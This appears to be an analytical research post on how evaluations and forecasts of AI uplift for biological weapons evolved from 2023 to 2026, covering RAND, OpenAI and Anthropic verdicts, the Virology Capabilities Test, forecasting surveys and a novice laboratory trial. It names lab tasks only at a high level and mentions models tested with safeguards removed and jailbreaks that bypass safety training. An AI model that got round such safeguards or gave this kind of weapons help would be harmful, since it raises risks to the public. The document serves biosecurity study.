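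In June 2025, OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, also said that the company expected some successors of its o3 model to reach the high-risk level (Fortune, 2025). The next month, OpenAI gave the "High" classification to ChatGPT Agent, which can browse the web and run code. According to *Risky Business*, from the nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, this meant that OpenAI saw a risk of the product meaningfully helping novices. OpenAI had already explained that it did not think it acceptable to wait for a biological attack before deciding how strong the safeguards should be.

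At RAND, by contrast, different people reached the new verdict by a different method. In *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, Brent and McKelvey (2025) talked with Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through a demanding virology procedure. They had no comparison group working without a model, so they did not measure uplift. RAND published the work in December 2025 as *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, 23 months after the original trial. This was not RAND's settled view. In a separate project that year, *Biosecurity governance across uncertain artificial intelligence futures*, RAND said that scientists and policymakers did not fully understand how capable the leading models were.

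### Failing to find uplift and failing to rule it out

A trial usually starts from the assumption that a model makes no difference, and gives that up only if the data are clear. A precautionary classification starts from the assumption that a model needs safeguards, and gives that up only if the data are clear. If T is the smallest uplift that would matter, then

uplift is found if the lower end of the interval is above 0

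uplift is ruled out if the upper end of the interval is below T

An interval that contains both 0 and T meets neither condition. RAND's interval ran from about −1.2 to +0.8. Nobody has agreed on a value of T for RAND's scale, but suppose that it is half a point. The same data would then show no significant uplift and would also fail to rule out a dangerous amount. An organisation could therefore move from "little uplift" to "cannot be ruled out" without testing a better model, just by changing which mistake it most wants to avoid. OpenAI had seen the problem in January 2024, when it noted that missing a real danger could cost far more than a false alarm. (RAND's chat logs and interviews also suggested that the models had been of little use, which the interval doesn't capture.)

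Some of the change did come from measurement. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) reports controlled trials in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with Claude Opus 4 and the internet scored much higher than those with the internet alone, and their plans contained far fewer critical failures. Anthropic presents this as an update to RAND's result. The comparison somewhat overstates the newer models' improvement, because Anthropic had removed their safeguards, while RAND's teams had to work around refusals.

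Anthropic had less laboratory evidence. In 2024 it ran a trial of basic procedures and found no evidence of uplift, but only eight people took part, and those without a model also did surprisingly well. By September 2025 the company had found uplift in written planning but not in laboratory work, and it still described the protections on Opus 4 as precautionary.

Much of the other evidence was test scores, including Claude's rise past expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test. In January 2025 the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) cited rapid progress on such tests as the reason large-scale risks from near-future models were increasingly hard to rule out. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports scores on a set of unpublished questions about the practical knowledge that biologists learn through lab work. Every model beat 63%, the score of a strong individual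 with a doctorate, but none beat the 80% that experts reached by consensus. These scores are for models working alone. In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices using models often scored well below the best model, so a test score can overstate what a beginner would gain.

### The verdicts of 2026

Anthropic's language became firmer over the following year. In 2025 Anthropic could "no longer confidently rule out" that Opus 4 would help people who had basic scientific training. In June 2026 it treated Claude Mythos 5 as having what it calls CB-1 capabilities, meaning that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. Later that year, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 had these capabilities.

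The doubt now concerned the next level up, CB-2, which covers novel weapons and the rare expertise they require. Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 fell short of CB-2 but called this much less clear than for earlier models. It judged the same of Mythos 5.1 "with some uncertainty". It also said outright that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

That last statement is a positive claim about uplift. For beginners, the position was less certain than the CB-1 label suggests. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *Behold Mythos!*, Anthropic still found it "difficult to say" whether people with undergraduate-level technical knowledge could misuse Mythos 5. The company was running more trials with people. Its documentation for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview lists two, one on virology protocols and one on catastrophic scenarios, which Anthropic treats separately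 from its automated tests. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) reported in August that a team at RAND was studying how AI agents might lower the expertise needed to make biological weapons.

Not all evaluators raised concerns in 2026. In November, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rated the biological risk of a new model, Beam, as "Limited" because it added an immaterial amount to the capabilities of existing open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. RAND and OpenAI reached similar verdicts in January 2024, but they had compared their models with the internet rather than with other AI models. By the Beam report's standard, a model could be far more useful than GPT-4 and still be rated "Limited". If five successive models each added 10% to what the one before could do, each gain might look immaterial, but the total gain would be 61%.

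### Weak models or a stricter standard

The reversals don't appear to have happened because the people who ran the trials had generalised from weak models. Mouton and colleagues declined to predict what later models would do, OpenAI expected that they might be dangerous, and Anthropic warned about its next models three months before it acted. Some of their readers are more likely to have generalised in this way, since they treated results from 2023 as a description of 2025. But those readers may only have been careless about dates, and showing that they were anchoring would require their estimates for a newer model.

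The early verdicts may instead have been right when given, and the later ones may have been precautionary decisions rather than measurements. This explanation fits what Anthropic and OpenAI did in mid-2025 fairly well, and it probably accounts for more of the reversal than anchoring does. But it is overstated, because RAND's data were too sparse to show that the models of 2023 gave no useful help, and by September 2025 Anthropic had measured a real gain in written planning.

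Neither explanation covers Brent and McKelvey, because they reached their verdict on an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic decided that the more recent Sonnet 3.7 did not need stronger protections. Brent and McKelvey disagree with the sceptics about tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people normally acquire by doing a task and find hard to put into words. Peppin and colleagues regard it as a serious barrier that a language model can't remove. Brent and McKelvey think evaluators overrate it, and point to people without formal training who completed complex technical work.

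If Brent and McKelvey are right, more people could succeed from written instructions than the sceptics think. But written instructions are also available on the internet, so people without a model would do better too, and the uplift from AI could be small even though the overall danger would be greater. In Anthropic's eight-person trial, the participants without a model also did well, which is weak evidence for this. Testing it properly would take a much larger laboratory trial, with harder tasks and an internet-only group.

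## The 2025 survey that placed a virology milestone after 2030

The people who described trials from 2023 as current gave no figures for newer models, so nobody can measure their error. The Forecasting Research Institute did collect such figures, by asking 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters when AI would reach certain milestones and how much more dangerous the world would be if it did. One milestone was for a model to match the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). The median respondent expected this after 2030. OpenAI's o3 did it in April 2025, about two months after the survey closed.

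Williams, Righetti and colleagues published the study in July 2025 as *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*. The error about the date is large and well documented, but it is much less clear that respondents' memories of flawed models caused it.

### The respondents and their questions

The Forecasting Research Institute recruited its experts from the faculty of top-ranked molecular biology laboratories, the Engineering Biology Research Consortium, workshops on AI and biosecurity, and biosecurity think tanks. According to its summary, 27 of the 46 reported expertise in both biosecurity and laboratory biology, and 78% had a doctorate. The superforecasters were invited for their performance in geopolitical tournaments, where they presumably learned little about virology. Some of the experts had attended workshops on this risk, so the group probably knew more about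 AI than biologists in general, which makes the late dates more surprising.

The survey ran from December 2024 to February 2025, TIME reported. Respondents first estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. They then estimated it again under thirteen scenarios, each assuming that AI had reached some capability. The scenarios about test results used an assumed date of the first quarter of 2026. Respondents also forecast when AI would actually reach these capabilities, and most experts said between 2030 and 2040.

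### How the VCT works

SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on preventing pandemics, wanted to know whether models could help with the kind of problem a researcher would take to a colleague. A question on the VCT describes an experiment that has gone wrong, often with an image, and asks what happened or what to do next.

SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* explains how the organisation built the test. The virologists it recruited, many of them at a conference, had just under six years of research experience on average and contributed more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed and edited each question without knowing who had written it, and SecureBio removed any that non-experts could answer by searching the web. It also excluded some material it considered too hazardous. The final test had 322 questions, 221 of them with images.

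SecureBio then gave expert virologists other questions from the set, on the topics each said they knew best. The virologists averaged 22.1%, even with internet access, while o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test. These scores are not quite comparable because the virologists answered only questions in their own specialities, so SecureBio also scored the models on each virologist's set of questions. On those sets, o3 beat 94% of the virologists.

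An average of 22% seems very low for specialists working in their own fields. The official answer to each question is the one a few virologists agreed on, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts are worse at identifying that consensus than it had expected. A model trained on the writing of the whole field has an advantage at this. SecureBio also noticed that models consistently disagreed with the official answer on a few questions, so some of those answers may be wrong.

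### From beating virologists to matching their best team

SecureBio's comparison with individuals did not settle the survey question, which was about teams. Virologists working together can correct one another, and the best of five teams is a harder opponent than a typical one. The institute and SecureBio therefore ran a follow-up study to establish how well teams do, and found that o3 already matched the top performers. (A caption in the institute's summary refers to AI outperforming the best team, but the text claims only a match.)

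TIME described the milestone more loosely, as AI surpassing human performance on the test. Models had already met that standard. According to SecureBio, the first model to beat the median virologist was Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024, ten months before the survey began. When respondents answered, several models on the market outscored most virologists on the test.

A model can quickly go from losing to winning against the best of several opponents. AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills* (2025) gives the share of virologists that each of five models outscored. For five virologists picked at random, a model's chance of outscoring all five is roughly that share raised to the fifth power.

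| Model | Share of virologists outscored | Chance of beating five picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 67% | 14% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 24% |
| o1 | 89% | 56% |
| o3 | 95% | 77% |

Teams would be harder to beat than individuals, so the last column overstates the models' chances of reaching the real milestone. But the pattern should be similar for teams. By this measure, GPT-4o was an average virologist and had almost no chance against the best of five, while o1, which was available before the survey closed, was already more likely than not to win. Someone who knew only that GPT-4o was about average could easily have thought that models were years away from beating the best team.

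The size of the error depends on how one reads the published wording. The abstract of *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* gives the median date as after 2030. If that means January 2031 at the earliest, respondents expected a wait of at least 70 months from the end of the survey, but the actual wait was about two months. Elsewhere the institute writes that respondents expected the capabilities to take "until 2030", which would still make the forecast more than four and a half years too late. The institute also thought it likely that models had already reached another of its milestones, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

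### What respondents thought would follow

The median expert put the risk of a large human-caused epidemic at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best team on the VCT. The superforecasters gave similar answers.

The institute also asked about a scenario in which AI had enabled half of non-experts to synthesise influenza virus, and the median expert put the risk at 1.25%. Respondents then assumed that companies kept their leading models closed and protected them against jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), and that the law required sellers of made-to-order DNA to check their customers and orders. These measures lowered the estimate to 0.4%, removing about nine-tenths of the increase.

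The 0.4% and 1.5% figures belong to different scenarios, and the summaries give no estimate of what the safeguards behind the 0.4% would do after a high VCT score. The 0.4% can easily be read as the level to which safeguards would reduce the 1.5%, because the study's abstract gives one figure soon after the other and TIME presents the safeguards as bringing the risk from today's AI back down.

The influenza figure is also odd because it is lower than the figure for the VCT. A high score on a written test is surely weaker evidence of danger than half of all non-experts being able to make a virus. With only 46 experts, the difference between 1.25% and 1.5% could be chance, but one would expect the influenza estimate to be much higher. Some of the other capabilities also raised the median by about as much as the VCT did. Perhaps respondents had a rough idea of how much riskier "dangerously capable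 AI" would make the world, and gave similar answers whenever a scenario sounded like it.

### Why the dates could be wrong and the consequences still informative

To predict when a model will match the best team, a respondent has to know how well models and virologists do on the test and how fast the models are improving. Few biologists know how well models do or how fast they are improving, and even SecureBio was wrong about how well virologists do. Predicting what would follow requires knowing what currently stops people from causing epidemics and how much of it is a shortage of expert advice, questions that biosecurity specialists have spent careers on.

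After the virologists had finished the test, SecureBio asked some of them whether a model that matched their performance would make them more productive in the laboratory. Almost all expected large gains. SecureBio then asked whether they used language models in their work, and all of them said no, even though models that good were already commercially available.

The two kinds of forecast are not entirely separate, however, because a person's overall estimate of the risk includes a guess about the date. If q is the chance that AI reaches the milestone by early 2026, and r is the risk in 2028 if it does not, then someone who accepts both of the survey's median figures must believe that

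0.3% = q × 1.5% + (1 − q) × r

Since r cannot be negative, q is at most 20%. If r is 0.2%, q is about 8%. A group's medians may not be consistent with one another as one person's beliefs would be, so this is only a guide to what a typical respondent thought. The baseline of 0.3% was therefore low partly because respondents thought the milestone was many years away. The 1.5% does not depend on q, and a respondent who learned that AI had reached the milestone should have moved their estimate to about that figure.

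TIME made that step for the respondents when its headline said that today's AI could make pandemics five times more likely. This is reasonable only if they would have stood by the 1.5% after seeing how AI reached the milestone. Someone who thinks an achievement is at least five years away, and is asked to suppose it happens within about a year, will probably imagine that AI has improved greatly in other ways too, and some of the extra risk comes from those imagined improvements. The real o3 had the test score but still had many of the familiar weaknesses, so a respondent could consistently have said 1.5% beforehand and something lower after seeing o3. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* surveyed a later panel, after o3's release, and the median was still 0.3%.

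No one has shown that the conditional forecasts are accurate either. The chance of ten years without such an epidemic would be 86% if the true risk were 1.5% a year and 97% if it were 0.3%, so a decade without one would be only very weak evidence for the lower figure. The forecasts are still useful as a record of what specialists consider dangerous and how much they think safeguards would help, but events have tested only the survey's forecast of the milestone date, which was wrong.

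### A test score is not practical help

A sceptic can accept every number above and still deny that o3 made an epidemic more likely. In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (June 2025), Ho and Berg reviewed the biological tests that AI companies were using and argued that the results are much easier to interpret when a model does badly. A low score is good evidence that a model adds little risk, but a high score could mean that the model is dangerous or only that the test leaves out the hard part.

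Ho and Berg considered the VCT more informative than competing tests. One of those uses published protocols with artificial errors added, and they pointed out that a real attacker could look up the correct version. Another resembles a science quiz. The VCT is closer to practical work, so a model beating experts on it is some evidence that the model could help an amateur. But they remained sceptical of inferring uplift from multiple-choice questions, and noted that such tests cannot measure physical skill or access to a laboratory.

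The VCT also measures only single answers to single questions, which Cai, who works on these tests at SecureBio, described as a limitation in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. A beginner would have to notice that something was wrong and describe it well enough to get a useful reply, whereas the VCT supplies a virologist's description. But a beginner can also ask follow-up questions, which the test doesn't allow. SecureBio accepts that asking a good question takes some expertise, but thinks that manuals, tutorials and the models themselves can get a beginner far enough to get stuck.

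The novices in Zhang and colleagues' study could use o3 but still scored well below o3's own 43.8% on VCT questions. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the VCT as a measure of relevant knowledge, not of the ability to carry out an attack from start to finish, which seems right.

This objection weakens the case for applying the 1.5% to the world after o3. It doesn't make the forecast dates any less wrong, since respondents had to forecast the test result itself, but it may help explain them. A biologist who had never seen the VCT could have read "matches the best team of virologists" and estimated when AI would be as useful in a laboratory as such a team. In early 2025, 2030 or later was a sensible answer to that question.

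### Was it anchoring?

An anchored respondent would have remembered a chatbot that invented a protocol or answered like a textbook, allowed for some improvement, and concluded that models would not match the best virologists for years. TIME reported that respondents did not know SecureBio was testing models on the VCT. The study's summaries do not include respondents' written reasons, what they were told about current scores, or which models they had used. Without these details, nobody can compare respondents who had different anchors.

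The superforecasters put the milestone about as late as the experts did, although they had no professional reason to ask a chatbot about virology. This is some evidence against the anchoring explanation, because if bad answers in a respondent's own field had caused the error, the specialists should have given later dates. It isn't decisive, since the superforecasters had probably seen the same chatbots make mistakes on other subjects. Another difficulty is that most virologists in SecureBio's sample were not using models at work. They were not the institute's respondents, but if the same was true of most biologists, many of the experts had little first-hand experience to anchor on. They could still have picked up a low opinion from colleagues or the news.

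Given how fast models were improving, a low opinion of current models could not by itself have produced such a late date. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (Justen, 2025) tested 27 models released between November 2022 and April 2025. Over those 29 months, the best score on the VCT's text-only questions rose more than fourfold, so it doubled at least once every 15 months or so. At that pace, a respondent in January 2025 who knew only a model with half of o3's score should have expected o3's score by about spring 2026. To arrive at January 2031, the respondent would have had to believe that the best models of the day scored about 1.4%. This estimate is rough, because scores can't keep doubling and the text-only questions are only part of the test. Even so, respondents must also have expected very slow progress or had some particular obstacle in mind.

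Anchoring could explain why the survey's respondents forecast slow progress, if they started from current models' flaws and hardly adjusted. There are at least three other explanations, and they could all be partly right.

One explanation is that respondents did not know the test and overrated the virologists. Most people would guess that a top team gets nearly everything right on questions about its own work. A respondent who expected a team to score 90% would have named a date that was much too late, even with a perfectly accurate view of AI, because individual specialists average 22%. SecureBio, which designed the test, was also surprised to find that models had overtaken experts a year earlier. If SecureBio could be this wrong about virologists after writing the questions and testing the models, it is hard to blame the survey's respondents for the same mistake, or to attribute it to their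 having seen a chatbot perform badly.

Respondents may also have doubted that models could read images, which about 69% of the questions included. A model that answered the text-only questions as well as o3 did overall, but got every image question wrong, would have scored about 14%, well below the average virologist. Even a perfect score on the text-only questions would have given it 31% overall. The images would therefore have been a good reason to say 2030 for a forecaster who thought models could only handle text. They do not seem to be what makes the test hard for people, since the Beam report gives the experts' average on the text-only part of a later version as 21.1%.

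This second explanation overlaps with anchoring. The first public version of ChatGPT could not read images, but the leading models could by the end of 2024. A respondent who still thought of images as an obstacle was relying on an outdated limitation, which is close to anchoring. But someone who knew that models could read holiday photographs, and doubted only that they could interpret a faint band on a gel, had misjudged a hard task.

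The remaining explanation is that respondents were cautious about dates in general. Most experts placed the whole range of capabilities between 2030 and 2040, which looks more like a general feeling that such things take a while than a separate judgment about each one. Caution is also a good habit for superforecasters, because most dramatic events in geopolitics do not happen on schedule. The people who gave late median dates may have thought an early result quite possible, and one early result does not prove that they were badly calibrated. All 68 respondents were also missing the same piece of information, so their forecasts should not be counted as 68 separate mistakes.

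That missing information probably explains more of the error than anchoring does. A model that beat about nine in ten virologists was available while people were still answering, and a respondent who knew this would have found it hard to predict that the best team would not be beaten for another six years. The institute could have tested this by giving the latest scores to a random half of the respondents. If their dates had moved to 2025 or 2026, ignorance of the scores would have been the main problem. Dates that stayed near 2030 would have meant that respondents were discounting good evidence about current models, making it much more plausible that they were still influenced by memories of worse ones.

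## The 2025 forecasting survey whose starting figures were out of date

The Forecasting Research Institute's respondents apparently did not know how well models were doing on the virology test. That same winter, the publisher AI Digest and researchers from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, ran a survey that gave other forecasters the best scores so far and asked what AI would have achieved by the end of 2025. Binksmith, Dean and Lifland (2025) report in *AI 2025 Forecasts* that 421 people responded between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. On most tests, their median forecast was close to the actual result. Several of the starting figures were out of date or soon became so, which makes the survey a rough check on how much an out-of-date starting point matters.

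The respondents were mostly enthusiasts, recruited through AI Digest's newsletter and social media. Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organisers, describes them as fairly junior. About 73% had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Half expected machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an extremely bad outcome. People with these views are unlikely to underestimate AI because of a disappointing experience with a chatbot.

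### Five benchmarks

The first five questions asked for the best score on tests related to AI research. RE-Bench has open-ended machine learning problems, where a score of 1 matches a strong reference solution. SWE-bench Verified uses real software problems, Cybench uses tasks from professional hacking competitions, OSWorld uses simple computer tasks, and FrontierMath uses very hard mathematics problems. The last column below shows the median respondent's expected gain divided by the actual gain, both measured from the original starting figure.

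| Test | Original start | After o3 | Median forecast | Result | Expected gain ÷ actual gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.94 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 1.27 |
| Cybench | 35% | no new figure | 62% | 82% | 0.57 |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | no new figure | 60% | 72.6% | 0.74 |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.98 |

The last column is what k would be in the anchoring formula if every respondent had started from the original figure and made no other mistake. For SWE-bench Verified it is above 1, so the median respondent adjusted too far. The same people, reasoning in the same way, can hardly have had a general habit of adjusting too little. (Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the result stood at 66.3%. The organisers later raised the result to 72.6%, so that forecast was a clear underestimate too.)

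The forecasts missed by the most on Cybench, where the starting figure was out of date from the outset. Respondents saw Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score of 35%, but Binksmith and colleagues later discovered that the US AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%. The median respondent expected a gain of 27 points. The same gain from 45% would have given 72%, halving the 20-point error. The same proportional increase from 45% would have given about 80%, which is almost exactly right, although multiplying makes little sense for a score that can't exceed 100%.

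Respondents rarely mentioned either figure in their explanations. A few dozen gave reasons, and Epoch AI found two common problems in them. Some respondents said the tasks were hard but did not extrapolate from earlier scores. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because these would invite scrutiny, a reason unrelated to how good the models were.

On OSWorld, cautious respondents tended to cite language models' known difficulty with images and screens. This is the closest the survey comes to an expert reasoning from a current model's flaws. Epoch AI thinks they overrated how much this difficulty mattered for the test, because a model could do many of the tasks without looking at the screen, which few people knew at the time.

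Respondents whose forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were too high had sensible arguments. Companies were training their models for this kind of task, and scores on a test usually climb quickly once they pass the halfway point. Epoch AI accepts most of this and is a little puzzled that the scores stopped near 81%, since the models it has run have between them solved 87% of the problems.

### Before and after o3

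OpenAI announced o3 about three weeks after the survey opened, and the organisers updated the figures on the page. According to Epoch AI, some respondents who gave low forecasts for SWE-bench Verified were still reasoning from 55% rather than o3's 71.7%. That should have lowered the median forecast, but the median was still too high.

The 71.7% figure may not have been the better starting point. Binksmith and colleagues did not count it when they checked progress in May 2025, because o3 had been allowed five attempts at each problem and their rules permitted one. Under those rules, the best score had risen only to 62% in December. Respondents who started from 71.7% therefore used an inflated number, which may partly explain why they overshot. The 24% figure for FrontierMath had a similar problem, since it came from OpenAI's own testing, and Epoch AI's tests of o3 gave 18.7% at most.

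The announcement split the respondents into two groups with different starting figures, as a test for anchoring requires. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 138 forecasters responded before the announcement and 275 after it. For FrontierMath, Epoch AI reports that the earlier group's median was around 30% below the result and the later group's around 10% above it. The earlier group's gap must be in percentage points, because Binksmith and colleagues say that its median was already below o3's 24%. If the later group's gap is too, the medians were about 11% and 51%.

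Putting these into the formula for two groups gives

51 − 11 = (1 − k) × (24 − 2)

so k is about −0.8, which is impossible if the groups differed only in their anchors. The earlier group expected a gain of 9 points from its starting figure, and the later one expected 27. The later group had just watched the best score go from 2% to 24% within two months of the test's publication, and reasonably concluded that progress was faster than anyone had thought.

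The RE-Bench forecasts support the same conclusion. Binksmith and colleagues describe those made after the o3 announcement as generally more bullish, although the benchmark's starting figure had barely changed. The news itself seems to have raised the forecasts.

The published data can't show how much the old figures lowered people's forecasts, because the groups differed in what they knew about AI as well as in what they read on the page, and respondents chose when to answer. The useful comparison would be between people who had all heard about o3 but had seen different figures. The published charts split respondents by when they answered, their experience and how risky they think AI is, but not by which figures they saw.

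### Revenue: a stale start and a wrong growth rate

The revenue question is the clearest case of a stale starting figure. The organisers asked for the combined annualised revenue (a recent month's revenue multiplied by 12) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI at the end of 2025. The median forecast was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

Respondents saw revenue figures that added up to $4.7 billion. The largest, $3.6 billion for OpenAI, dated from August 2024, and by December OpenAI's revenue was about $5.5 billion. Adding Anthropic's $0.9 billion, Epoch AI puts the true starting figure at about $6.4 billion. Many respondents wrote that they expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling from $6.4 billion would give $19.2 billion. Epoch AI concludes that the old figure explains part of the error, but the extraordinary revenue growth explains more.

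This slightly understates the effect of the old figure. Tripling $4.7 billion gives only $14 billion, so the median respondent must have expected about 3.4-fold growth, regardless of the rate given in the written reasons. The table shows the effect of correcting the starting figure, the growth rate or both.

| Starting figure | Growth in a year | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| $4.7 billion (shown) | 3.4 times (implied by the median) | $16 billion |
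| $6.4 billion (correct) | 3 times (top of the range respondents gave) | $19 billion |
| $6.4 billion (correct) | 3.4 times (implied by the median) | $22 billion |
| $4.7 billion (shown) | 4.75 times (correct) | $22 billion |
| $6.4 billion (correct) | 4.75 times (correct) | $30.4 billion |

The forecast was too low by a factor of 1.9. The outdated starting figure accounts for a factor of 1.36 and the wrong growth rate for a factor of 1.40, so on this reading the two errors were about equally large. On Epoch AI's reading, the growth rate mattered considerably more. On either reading, the median would still have been far below $30 billion with a correct starting figure.

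Both calculations assume that people multiplied the figure they were shown. Ajeya Cotra, who finished third overall in the survey, did this. Cotra had predicted about $17 billion, and at first blamed the error on misreading the question as asking for total revenue in 2025. Cotra later concluded on the blog Planned Obsolescence that the misreading would not have changed the answer, because the forecast must have come from multiplying the organisers' figure by some plausible growth rate.

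The organisers also showed respondents OpenAI's own projection of $11.6 billion in revenue for 2025. Adding a few billion to that for Anthropic and xAI would also have given about $16 billion. Of the 33 respondents who explained their revenue forecasts, 22 were too vague for Epoch AI to tell even which kind of revenue they meant, so it is unclear how common either method was.

An attentive respondent could have corrected for the old figure, since the page gave its date. Revenue that triples every year grows 4.3 times in the 16 months from August 2024 to December 2025. Applying that growth to OpenAI's revenue and tripling that of the other two companies gives about $19 billion. Few respondents seem to have made this correction, which is a modest sign of anchoring, though they may just have spent little time on the question.

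Underestimating the growth rate is harder to call an anchoring error. You and Bye (2026) estimate in *An update on AI's most important number* that the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic grew 3.1 times in 2024 and 4.7 times in 2025. A forecaster who had perfect figures for 2024 and expected the same growth in 2025 would have predicted $20 billion. Even that would have looked bold, because growth usually slows as companies get larger.

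Forecasters can underestimate growth even when their starting figures are current. Anthropic knew its own revenue, but Epoch AI cites reports that it projected at most fourfold growth for 2026. By the end of July, according to You and Bye, its revenue had reportedly grown more than sevenfold, from $9 billion to $65 billion.

Respondents were also too sure of their revenue forecasts. Of the ranges they thought 80% likely to contain the answer, only 58% did, compared with 87% for SWE-bench Verified. A copy of the question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported* (2024), had a median of $15.7 billion when only seven people had answered it. The site's estimate was $29.9 billion by the time 13 had.

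### OpenAI's risk levels

The questions closest to uplift were about whether OpenAI would raise its official risk levels. The median respondent gave a 60% chance that cybersecurity would go from "low" to "medium" and a 65% chance that model autonomy would do the same, and both did. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the median respondent gave a 30% chance of a rise from "medium" to "high", and the organisers resolved that question as "yes" too. Nine forecasters who answered a copy of it, Metaculus' *Will an AI system be reported by OpenAI as of December 31st* (2024), put the chance only slightly higher, at 40%.

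Under OpenAI's rules at the time, a model counted as "high" if it could either help an expert develop a new kind of threat or meaningfully improve the ability of someone with basic training to create a known one. Many respondents argued that truly novel threats would be too hard for a model. Epoch AI thinks they were right, but a model could still qualify by helping people with basic training. They also doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help, which Epoch AI thinks was wrong. Some probably also expected OpenAI to play down the risk, as they had with Cybench.

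One "yes" does not refute a forecast of 30%, because events with a 30% chance happen three times in ten. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the difference between the stated probability and the outcome, counting "yes" as 1. Lower scores are better. The three median forecasts scored 0.26 on average, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The respondents' detailed views about AI therefore gave them no advantage over answering 50%, though three related questions are far too few to judge anyone by.

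The "yes" is also less reliable than a test score. OpenAI replaced its rules in April 2025, and in May Binksmith and colleagues expected to declare the question unresolvable. Shortly before, OpenAI had warned that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices. Because OpenAI's classification was partly precautionary, it shows that the company was worried but doesn't measure how much a novice would gain.

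These respondents expected rapid progress and were nearly right about mathematics and machine learning, so their doubts about biology are hard to attribute to a low opinion of AI in general. They may still have had a low opinion of chatbots as laboratory advisers. Epoch AI's summary of their written reasons covers how high OpenAI set its threshold and the company's incentives, but mentions no bad chatbot answers that respondents remembered.

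### The 2026 edition

AI Digest and the AI Futures Project repeated the survey in January 2026, with new questions that resolve on 31 December. One is about how fast METR's time horizon doubles. In a matching market on the betting site Manifold, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?*, traders were at one point almost evenly split over whether the answer would be above or below four months. A trader there noticed that METR had revised the starting figures, from late 2025, upwards, which makes later growth look slower.

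Early evidence on how forecasters are doing comes from individuals. In April the organisers wrote in AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that AI coding had advanced faster than they expected over the previous three to five months. In January Cotra had forecast, this time from an up-to-date starting figure, that the three companies' revenue would grow 3.6 times to $110 billion by December. OpenAI and Anthropic alone had reached $105 billion by August.

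Cotra's forecast of a 24-hour time horizon looked too low within weeks, and in Planned Obsolescence (2026) Cotra replaced it with a guess of more than 100 hours. In August, Cotra reviewed ten predictions in Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), covering five tasks that AI would probably manage by December and five that it probably wouldn't. Several systems had already earned perfect scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and one model had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours. But Cotra found no clear case of an AI organising a child's birthday party from start to finish, and AI was still far from organising a wedding for 100 guests. Overall, Cotra judged that milestones were arriving 30% to 50% faster than predicted, with mathematics well ahead and practical organisation roughly on schedule.

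## The laboratory trial in which experts expected too much of AI

Many respondents to AI Digest's survey doubted that models would give non-experts meaningful help in biology. In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a nonprofit that measures what AI can do in biology, tested this by having beginners do laboratory work, some with AI models and some without. The median forecaster in a companion survey expected models to more than double the share of beginners who completed the core tasks. But slightly fewer beginners completed them with models than without.

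### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people around Boston for *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. The models ran without their safety classifiers (filters that block dangerous questions), so refusals should have mattered much less than in RAND's trial. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before learning which group they were in.

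The participants then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but had to work out which methods and materials to use without instructions. The five tasks represented the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Three were core tasks, and the main measure was how many participants completed all three. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used a model.

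| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring tiny volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Keeping human cells alive (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling pieces of DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

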